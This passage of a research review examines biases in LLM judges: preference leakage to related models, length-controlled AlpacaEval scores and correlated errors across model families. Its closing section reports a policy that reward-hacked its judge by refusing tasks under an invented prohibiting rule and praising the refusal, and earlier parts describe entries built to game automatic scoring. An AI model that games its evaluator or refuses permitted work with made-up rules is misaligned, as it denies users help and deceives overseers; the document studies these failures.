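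A related judge is thus only part of the problem for a policy trained on preference labels. Repeated rounds of labelling and training might strengthen a bias that one round of DPO barely passes on. If a project fine-tunes its policy on a model's answers and then trains it on the same model's labels, the policy can pick up that model's biases from both.

### What the judges respond to

Judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing. When the researchers asked them to identify their students' answers, accuracy was between 41% and 53% for single answers and between 30% and 52% for pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. BERT, a small language model, was trained on the students' answers and could then tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% by guessing. The generators had evidently left clear traces in their students'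 writing, and a judge can reward such traces without being able to say where they come from. Hiding the names of the models would therefore not prevent leakage.

To find out which traces mattered, Li, Sun and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the original style (such as tone and sentence rhythm) lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the original formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, removing either style or formatting lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but changing the wording had almost no effect.

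These features clearly account for some of the leakage. How much each contributes is less certain, because a rewriting model adds its own style to every answer, and a rewrite that targeted no particular feature might also have lowered the score. No version removed all three kinds of feature, so the remaining 9% could come from some combination of them or from something else.

The researchers also tested five remedies on pairs of answers with human labels. One answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, and GPT-4 was the judge. They measured error bias, the difference between two error rates. Suppose the judge wrongly picks the student's answer in 30 of 100 pairs where people preferred the unrelated model's answer, and wrongly picks the unrelated model's answer in 12 of 100 pairs where people preferred the student's. The error bias is then 30 minus 12, or 18 points. Before any remedy,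 the researchers found an error bias of 17.8 points.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against favoritism | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration helped much. It estimates the judge's bias from held-out examples similar to the current comparison, then adjusts the verdict by that amount. Evaluators need suitable examples and must know which answers come from a related model, and some bias still remains. The failure of paraphrasing is hard to reconcile with the rewriting experiment. The two tests used different data and measures, so rewriting may make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people.

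### Small judges that learn from a large one

Training can also pass a large model's preferences to a smaller judge. Developers often fine-tune a small open model on GPT-4's verdicts to get a cheap judge. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges overrate GPT-4's answers, and called this teacher preference bias.

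In one experiment, researchers trained Mistral 7B on verdicts from GPT-4 and, separately, on verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then tested both judges on pairs from *OffsetBias* in which GPT-4 had written the flawed answer and another model the better one. The untrained Mistral model chose correctly 32.2% of the time, the judge trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts 26.9%, and the judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts 18.2%. Training on GPT-4's verdicts made the judge worse at rejecting GPT-4's flawed answers even though it made the judge more accurate in general, raising its accuracy on MT-Bench, a standard set of human preferences, from 57.1% to 70.0%.

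All three results are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the flawed answers were designed to look good. A low score on this test therefore partly reflects a preference for polished answers, even flawed ones, regardless of who wrote them. Comparing the two teachers is more informative, though a GPT-4 teacher might also pass on a stronger general preference for polished answers.

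GPT-4's written explanations seem to carry some of the bias. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which both teachers had picked the same answer, the judge trained by GPT-4 still scored 18.0%, against 23.0% for the one trained by GPT-3.5. The two training sets had identical labels, so the remaining difference must come from the explanations or from chance. In one example, GPT-4 gave credit in its explanation for citations and depth of reasoning, which are common in its own answers.

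Their remedy adds a second, less biased model that helps filter out doubtful labels, then lists serious flaws in each answer and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to account for them. With GPT-3.5 as the second model, accuracy on MT-Bench rose slightly, to 71.5%. Accuracy on the flawed answers rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, so the judge was still wrong on most of them. This result also depended heavily on how strictly the method filtered labels, and a stricter setting reduced accuracy to 23.9%.

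The judge that scores a model can be related to the judge that labeled its training data, even if the project never uses the same judge twice. If a small judge that learned from GPT-4 labels the data, and GPT-4 then scores a model trained on those labels, the two judges may share many preferences despite their different names and sizes. A reader would have to check how the developers trained the small judge to find the connection.

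### The same circle in search and translation

Search researchers have studied a more direct version of this problem. Language models increasingly rank search results and also judge whether each result is relevant. These tasks are nearly the same, so a model that does both is largely checking its own decisions.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared rankers built on language models with "oracle" rankings made from human relevance labels. On a 2019 test set judged by human labels, the best oracle ranking scored 0.892 out of 1 and a Gemini 1.5 Flash ranker scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the order reversed, and the oracle ranking scored 0.864 and the Gemini ranker 0.947.

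Some of that reversal was inevitable. The oracle copies the same human labels that are used to score it, so any judge that ever disagrees with those labels will give it a lower score. Comparing only the language-model rankers avoids this problem. On the 2020 test set, the Gemini ranker came third of seven when scored with human labels, but all three of the larger Gemini judges ranked it first. The differences in the human scores were small, and the test had only 54 queries. But Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the Gemini ranker significantly better than a ranker built on FLAN-UL2, another Google model, in both years, while the difference was not significant with human labels in either year.

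Balog and colleagues also found that a judge doesn't always favor text from a related model. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the rewritten passages as more relevant than the originals. If anything, it gave them slightly more low ratings. Style probably matters less when a judge decides whether a passage answers a query than when it decides which of two chat answers is better.

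Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, turned eight rankers from three families into judges and had each of them score all eight. The judges tended to place their own ranker first and others from the same family next. For example, a 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge put its own ranker first and the 13-billion version second, and the 13-billion judge did the reverse. Judges from two of the families also favored each other's rankers over those of the third. A ranker puts the documents it rates as most relevant at the top, so a judge made from it would be expected to score its ranking highly. The preference for other members of the family is better evidence that related models share errors. Meng and colleagues caution that the human labels may underrate the third family, since people had never assessed many of the documents it ranked highly.

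This circularity makes Umbrela's rankings least reliable among the best systems. When Dietz and colleagues re-sorted search results by Umbrela's ratings, the correlation between Umbrela's ordering of 60 systems and the human ordering fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems it was 0.44, so Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed on about 28% of the pairs of systems. This matters because researchers usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Entrants can also exploit the weakness deliberately. Balog and colleagues cite an entry to the same 2024 evaluation, built for this purpose, that came 5th under automatic scoring and 28th under human assessment.

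Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues without new experiments that such failures will become more common even if nobody intends them. Developers have good reason to build a judge that agrees with people into their systems, but its earlier record applies less as more systems contain it. Developers could also build in common safeguards, such as several judges or varied instructions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also warns against treating agreement between a judge and a model as independent verification.

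*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) describes a similar problem in machine translation, called metric interference. A translation system can produce many versions of a sentence and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. If researchers then report that same metric's score, it includes the metric's errors that helped that version get chosen.

Suppose a system writes 100 translations of a sentence, and a metric's score for each is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring translation is about 3.5 points better than a typical one on the metric, but only about 1.8 points better in true quality. A second metric with unrelated errors would show a gain of about 1.8, while one that shared some of the first metric's errors would show more. The same thing happens when a team chooses a debiasing method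 by win rate.

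## What length-controlled win rates remove and what they leave

The length-controlled win rate is the best-known way to correct a biased judge's scores without replacing the judge. It estimates how often the judge would prefer a policy's answers if they were as long as the reference model's. The adjustment removes much of the credit the judge gives for length, but the judge's other biases still affect the score.

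### How the adjustment works

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) built the adjustment for AlpacaEval 2 in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers and also acts as the judge, estimating the probability that the other model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's developers at first made no correction for length, because people in their data also favored longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, they found that models could gain much more from the judge's bias toward length than they probably could have with human readers.

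The correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. For an evaluated model $A$, the reference model $R$ and a prompt $x$, it has three terms:

$$P(A \text{ beats } R) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_A - \theta_R}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_A \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_R}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_A - \psi_R)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

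The model term is the judge's general preference for $A$ over $R$ after accounting for the other two terms. In the length term, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_R$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts, and $\phi_A$ is how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length. The instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for the reference model. If GPT-4 Turbo were weak at coding, for example, its opponents would win more often on coding prompts, and $\gamma_x$ would capture that.

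The tanh function maps the length difference to the range from −1 to 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected that once one answer is much longer than the other, additional length would hardly affect the verdict.

To get the controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts:

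$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_R + (\psi_A - \psi_R)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if $A$ scores 30% against $R$, then $R$ scores 70% against $A$. Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged.

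The fitting also includes a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_A$ (regularization) to discourage a form of cheating. Suppose a developer cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the reference answer and about as long. The model loses whenever its answer is short, so a regression without the penalty attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers in this way, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate without the penalty was 25.9%. With the penalty, the regression attributed more of the losses to the model itself, and the controlled rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

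### How much of the length effect it removed

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates for four of the models, all from 2023:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Default: raw | Default: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
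| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-controlled rate by only about 10. Measured in log-odds, length control removed almost four-fifths of the effect. Some of the remaining effect may reflect real quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful. Mixtral's controlled rate hardly moved, while Claude 2.1's rose five points when it wrote more, enough to match the default answers of the June 2023 GPT-4.

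The adjustment also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Among the top 15 systems in March 2024, the three that fell furthest dropped eight places each, and all had "PairRM" in their names. PairRM is the small ranking model that labelled the data for one of Kim and colleagues' baselines. Dubois and colleagues suggest that open models had exploited the benchmark's length bias. The three PairRM systems may have inherited a bias toward length from PairRM, although we can't tell from their names exactly how their developers used it.

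Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those from people's votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which has biases of its own. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the controlled one. A bootstrap test, which recalculates the difference on many random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement may be due to chance. The 38 models also differed in ability far more than two versions of a policy, before and after debiasing, normally would. A score can rank GPT-4 above a weak 7-billion-parameter model and still be too imprecise to rank two versions of the same policy.

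### Other ways to hold length equal

Two simpler corrections were already in circulation. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two figures, the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the reference and the win rate where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues compared both with their own method:

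| Score | Points gained by truncating answers | Variation between concise, default and detailed prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The length-balanced rate is easy to exploit because a few prompts can determine half the score. If a model's answer is longer than the reference on only ten of the benchmark's 805 prompts and wins on nine of them, those ten prompts contribute 45 percentage points. Length normalization did surprisingly well and was harder to exploit by truncation than the regression. But its result is not a true win rate, so a model compared with itself may not score 50% if the two sets of answers differ in length.

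Another approach is to change the reference answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with the reference from the same length band, so it doesn't need a regression to estimate the effect of length.

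They used it to check how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. TÜLU 2 is a family of open models with versions from before and after DPO, which made their answers about 40% longer.

| Model size | Gain from DPO, AlpacaEval (raw) | Gain from DPO, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13 billion | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

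DPO improved all three models even against references of similar length. In log-odds, matching the lengths shrinks the gain by a third for the largest model and by nearly half for the smallest. The reduction looks smaller in percentage points, between a sixth and a third, because the models start from higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, where the same change in log-odds is worth more points.

AdapAlpaca controls length only roughly, since a 390-word answer can still be compared with a 210-word reference. The references may also differ in quality, because GPT-4 Turbo might have to pad one answer to reach 800 words and omit something important from another to stay under 200. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting an answer's length can change its quality.

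### What the regression assumes

Setting the length term to zero makes sense only if we want to compare answers of equal length. Users read answers at the length the policy writes them, and a policy that writes too much or too little is worse for them. A length-controlled win rate excludes this effect by design.

Hu and colleagues criticize the controlled rate on these grounds. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers, for detailed answers, and for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical, using what they call a "Quality Enhancement" prompt. People then compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers and, separately, with AdapAlpaca's length-matched references:

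| Prompt | Judge: raw | Judge: length-controlled | People: ordinary reference | People: length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People's verdicts against the ordinary reference are much closer to the raw rates than to the controlled rates, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But those people were judging answers of different lengths, while the controlled rate estimates the result if the lengths were equal. The length-matched comparison is a fairer test, and the controlled rate's average error against it is 5.7 points, down from 16.4. This is still a rough check, because the two comparisons use different reference answers.

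The largest remaining error is in the Quality Enhancement row. People preferred those answers 58.9% of the time when the references were about as long, but the length-controlled rate was 49.4%, as if the prompt had not improved the answers. The regression seems to have removed some credit for real quality along with the credit for length.

The way the regression estimates $\phi_A$ could produce this kind of error. It uses whether a model wins more often on the prompts where it writes more, rather than comparing longer and shorter answers with the same content. Suppose a policy writes long, accurate answers about history and short, weak ones about chemistry. It will win more often when it writes more, even if length has no effect on the judge's choices. The instruction term helps only if the prompts that suit this policy are also the ones that are hard or easy for the reference model.

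The opposite error can happen if a policy is consistently wordy. Suppose its answers are almost always 200 to 600 characters longer than the reference answers, with a standard deviation of 100. The tanh value then stays between 0.96 and 1.00, so the regression can hardly distinguish the effect of length from a general preference for the model. Because of the penalty on $\phi_A$, most of the length effect is attributed to the model term and stays in the controlled score. Real answers usually vary more than this, but a policy that consistently writes too much may get less correction than one that does so only sometimes.

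The tanh shape is also an assumption. Under it, 300 extra characters have the same effect whether the reference answer has 200 characters or 3,000, and being shorter than the reference hurts an answer as much as being longer by the same amount helps it. If AlpacaEval's judge is most sensitive to length among short answers, like the reward models that Zhao, Cai and colleagues examined, being unusually short hurts an answer more than an equal excess helps it, and the formula cannot represent that difference.

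### The judge's other biases stay in the score

Even if the regression estimated the length effect perfectly, the score would still contain everything else the judge overvalues. The three invented policies from earlier, which are all equally good, make this easy to see. Suppose the regression recovers the judge's undue weight on length exactly:

| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Unbiased judge |
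|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 75.4% | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| Length removed | 57.9% | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| Length replaced by lists | 75.0% | 75.0% | 55.0% |

After the adjustment, the policy that simply stopped writing too much no longer appears to get worse. But the policy that replaced length with lists now appears to gain 17 points, although its raw win rate held steady. This happens because the adjustment removes the original policy's credit for length but leaves the new policy's credit for lists. A team that reported shorter answers and a 17-point rise in the length-controlled win rate would seem to have strong evidence of success, even though quality had not changed.

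Real judges also have biases that length does not account for. *Play Favorites* (2025) measured how much judges overrate their own answers and those of related models, compared with human scores. Adding a length term to the regression barely changed the estimates. A length-controlled win rate can therefore still include the kind of favoritism that Li, Sun and colleagues found judges show toward their students.

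Adjusting for length also does almost nothing about a judge's preference for formatting when two versions of an answer are about equally long. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred the version with markdown formatting to plain prose, at rates between 73% and 97%. The human rate was 57%, based on only two annotators and 30 pairs. The gap between humans and the judge at 73% is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 57% and 97% is hard to attribute to the small sample.

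### When the method and the score both correct for length

Researchers often use a length-controlled win rate to evaluate methods meant to remove length bias. The score cannot show whether such a method worked, because the adjustment sets aside the difference in length that the method was supposed to remove. In the table, the wordy policy and the policy that stopped being wordy both score 57.9%. If the controlled rate rises, the cause must be better answers, another artifact, chance, or an error in the adjustment.

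Errors in the adjustment matter more here than in most comparisons because a length-debiasing method changes the length of the answers. If two policies write equally long answers, much of the error cancels. Suppose the judge's undue weight on length is 0.8 and the regression overestimates it by 20%. The wordy policy then gets a controlled rate of 54.0%. After debiasing, there is no length difference to adjust for, and the rate is 57.9%. The method appears to have improved the answers by about four points when it has only shortened them. If the regression instead underestimates the weight by 20%, the method appears to have made the answers about four points worse.

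An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how hard such results are to interpret. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on pairs labelled by model size, as some of *Olmo 3*'s data later was. The response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was always labelled better than the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They then trained a second policy on the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o, which agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels. The two policies had similar averages over 11 benchmarks, 63.4 with the size-based labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse than the other, which scored 36.1.

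Geng and colleagues think the length correction is the likely reason. GPT-4o probably favored longer answers when it labelled the pairs, and the policy trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer. The size-based labels may have pushed the other way, because their winners averaged 709 tokens and their losers 777. (Very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.)

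This explanation is incomplete. An accurate correction removes the credit a policy got for writing more, so it should leave that policy level with an equally good one that writes less, not behind it. If the policy with longer answers falls behind, the regression must have overcorrected, the judge must have rated its answers lower for some other reason, or the difference was partly chance. One such reason could be that the policy learned more about length and less about quality from GPT-4o's labels. The controlled rate alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. The measured increase of 200 characters is more direct evidence of a length bias in the labels than the lower score is.

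The results of Li and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a method designed to remove the bias. They compared policies trained with several reward models, including their own and ALBM, an earlier one that also corrects for length. These are the AlpacaEval results for policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 31.3% | 19.7% |
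| ALBM | 26.8% | 10.6% |

The new method leads on both scores, but its lead in log-odds grows from 0.22 before the length adjustment to 0.72 after it. About 70% of the controlled lead therefore comes from the regression subtracting less from its score. On Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts, its answers were only 6% shorter than ALBM's (679 tokens against 722). If the gap on AlpacaEval was similar, length alone is unlikely to explain such different adjustments. Most of the difference may come from the length coefficients, which are fitted separately for each method, and an error in either coefficient would change the lead.

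With another starting model, adjusting for length reversed the order. A policy trained with Skywork, a popular open reward model, had a slightly higher raw win rate than the new method (10.2% to 9.5%) but a lower length-controlled rate (3.9% to 5.5%). The reversal could mean that Skywork's policy relied more on length, or that the adjustment penalized longer answers too heavily.

Reporting the raw rate, the controlled rate and the average length would at least show the size of the adjustment. If a corrected policy's answers match the reference answers in length on nearly every prompt, the raw and controlled rates should be nearly equal, and errors in the length adjustment cannot explain a high score. The score could still be high because the answers are better or because the policy has shifted to another artifact that the judge favors.

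### Style control and AlpacaEval in 2026

Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression can handle other biases if researchers add them as extra terms. Chatbot Arena introduced a style-controlled ranking in 2024 that does this for human votes, and Arena-Hard offers a similar option for an AI judge's verdicts. Both adjust for length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists.

With an accurate list term, setting both the length and list differences to zero gives each of the three invented policies 55.0%, the same as the unbiased judge. In practice, the regression has to estimate the list term from variation in how much the answers use lists. A policy that turns everything into lists has almost no such variation in its own answers, so a coefficient fitted to that policy alone would be unreliable, even though this is the policy that most needs the correction. Chatbot Arena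 reduces this problem by estimating one coefficient from many models together, but this assumes that lists have the same effect for every model.

Style control also works only for features that someone has thought of and can measure. Headers are easy to count, but nobody has an equally simple count for flattery or for vague answers that sound reasonable. If a policy moves from lists to flattery, a score that adjusts for length and lists will be as misleading as the controlled rate was in the table. A model that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt has even reached a high length-controlled win rate.

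AlpacaEval 2 is old by 2026 standards, as its usual reference model and judge date from November 2023, but researchers working with small open models still use it. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports raw and length-controlled win rates under the official protocol. Others have used the length-control regression without the benchmark, as *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did to compare personalized answers. AlpacaEval is probably much less informative for the strongest current models. They should beat a 2023 model on most of its fairly simple prompts, and when two versions of a policy both win nearly every comparison, their win rates can hardly show which is better.

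## Whether a judge from another model family breaks the circle

Adjusting a judge's score for length leaves its other biases in place, so a more direct remedy is to use a different judge. If a policy's score rose because it learned the biases of the judge that labelled its data, a judge with different biases should show a smaller gain. This works for biases specific to the labelling judge. However, models from different developers share many of their errors, and changing the judge cannot expose a bias that both judges have.

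### What a held-out judge must be independent of

A held-out judge is an evaluation judge that had no part in labelling the data, training the policy or choosing between its versions. Checking which model wrote the labels is easy, but not enough to show that a judge is held out. The preference leakage experiments suggest that a large evaluation judge is not independent if the small labelling judge was trained on its verdicts, even if the two come from different companies.

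A judge's name may not reveal such links. The Decider, a judge from the search company Perplexity, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen. Rao and Callison-Burch report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) that the Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label part of its data. A team that labelled its own data with GPT-5.6 and evaluated with the Decider might not realize that the two judges were related.

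A judge also stops being held out once developers use its scores to choose settings or versions, so it is safer to finish the policy first and score it once. Models used in the debiasing method are not held out either. If GPT-4o rewrites answers to create counterexamples, a GPT-4 judge is not fully held out.

These precautions stop a policy from adapting to its evaluator. But the evaluator may still share the labelling judge's biases for reasons outside the project, such as similar training data.

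### Models from different developers make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

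| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The random baseline makes the argument look stronger than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract unrelated models too. Differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative. On Helm, a regression estimated about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. Agreement was 2 points higher if the models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher if both were instead one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

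Relatedness therefore matters, but strong models make similar mistakes even when unrelated. Part of this similarity could come from errors in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key counts as wrong. If the rest is real, a team that picks the strongest available judge from another company may gain less independence than it expects.

Shared mistakes can inflate a score without any favoritism. Suppose a judge marks a policy's answers to 1,000 questions by comparing them with its own. The policy is wrong on 400 questions and the judge on 200, including 160 that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 160, the judge marks 96 wrong answers as correct. It also marks 40 correct answers as wrong because its own answers to those questions are wrong. The policy then scores 65.6%, although its true accuracy is 60%. If they gave the same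 wrong answer at the random rate of a third, it would score 61.3%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern when they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Their similarity measure is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

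$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over questions, if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement we would expect from two independent models that are right equally often. For questions with $k$ options, where the models give the correct option average probabilities $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, it is

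$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{k-1}$$

If two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they would agree on 50% of questions, 49% where both are right and 1% where both choose the same wrong option. If they instead agree on 70%, CAPA is $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5)$, or 0.4. CAPA is 0 when the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and its maximum is 1.

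The researchers computed CAPA between nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. The 39 models then answered the same questions without the multiple-choice options, and each judge marked those answers right or wrong without an answer key. A judge's marks correlated strongly with its similarity to the model (0.84 on average). Much of that correlation was legitimate, because capable judges resemble capable models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, lowest for Llama 3.3 70B and highest for several smaller judges.

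In one case, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge marked 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter version as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues conclude that excluding the judge from the ranking is not enough, because it may favor any model that resembles it. The control for accuracy is imperfect because a model's accuracy can change when the answer options are removed, which may explain some of the remaining correlation.

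### Judges from different vendors on the same criteria

Models that share a false belief about chemistry may not share a taste for long answers. Rao and Callison-Burch studied a task much closer to scoring a chat model. They collected 5,003 judgments that people had made about essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, each on a single criterion such as helpfulness. Three language models judged the same items: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. So did Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no explanation.

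Seven of the nine collections used graded scales. On every one, the four judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Agreement here is a weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily:

| Material | Between judges | Judges and human labels | One human rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
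| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in topical conversations | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

This pattern alone doesn't prove that the judges share a bias. Human labels are noisy, and judges without that noise would agree more with one another than with the labels. On two of the collections in the table, the judges agreed with the labels better than a single human rater agreed with the other raters.

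The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of the seven graded collections, 84 in all. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 242 times out of 252, or 96.0%. The researchers would have expected 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human label. The same vendors' more expensive models repeated 94.8%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5% against an expected 47.9%, although the Decider's partial training on OpenAI labels could explain some of that overlap.

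Many of these errors are debatable. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on, so some may be reasonable minority views. The judges also tended to rate more harshly than people did. If they are equally harsh toward two policies, the harshness cancels in the comparison and would have little effect on the win rate. It becomes a problem if the judges are harsher toward a feature that one policy uses more.

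### A policy that pleased both its judge and the judge's teacher

The experiments so far tested judges on answers that nobody had optimized against them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues studied policies that had trained against a judge for a long time. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained small Qwen judges on those scores and used the judges' scores as the reward for policies, including one based on Llama 3.1 8B. They then had gpt-oss-120b score the finished policies. For the Llama policy, the judge, policy and evaluator came from three different companies, but the judge had learned what to reward from the evaluator.

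Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Policies trained with any of them eventually earned close to the maximum from their own judge. The evaluator's scores depended on how the judge had learned:

| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's view of the final policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, direct scores | 87.8 | Poor |
| Qwen3 14B, direct scores with written criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Poor |
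| Qwen3 4B, reasoning without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 85.1 | Poor |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Very good |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 would be perfect.)

In the three cases with poor results, the policies had found weaknesses specific to the small judge, and the larger judge exposed them, so a related evaluator can still catch some failures. With the last judge, the evaluator's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. When the researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's answers, they found that it consistently refused the task. Its answers claimed that an invented rule prohibited the request, then praised the refusal. The judges had instructions to give very low marks to answers crafted to win a high score, and further changes to the instructions did not help.

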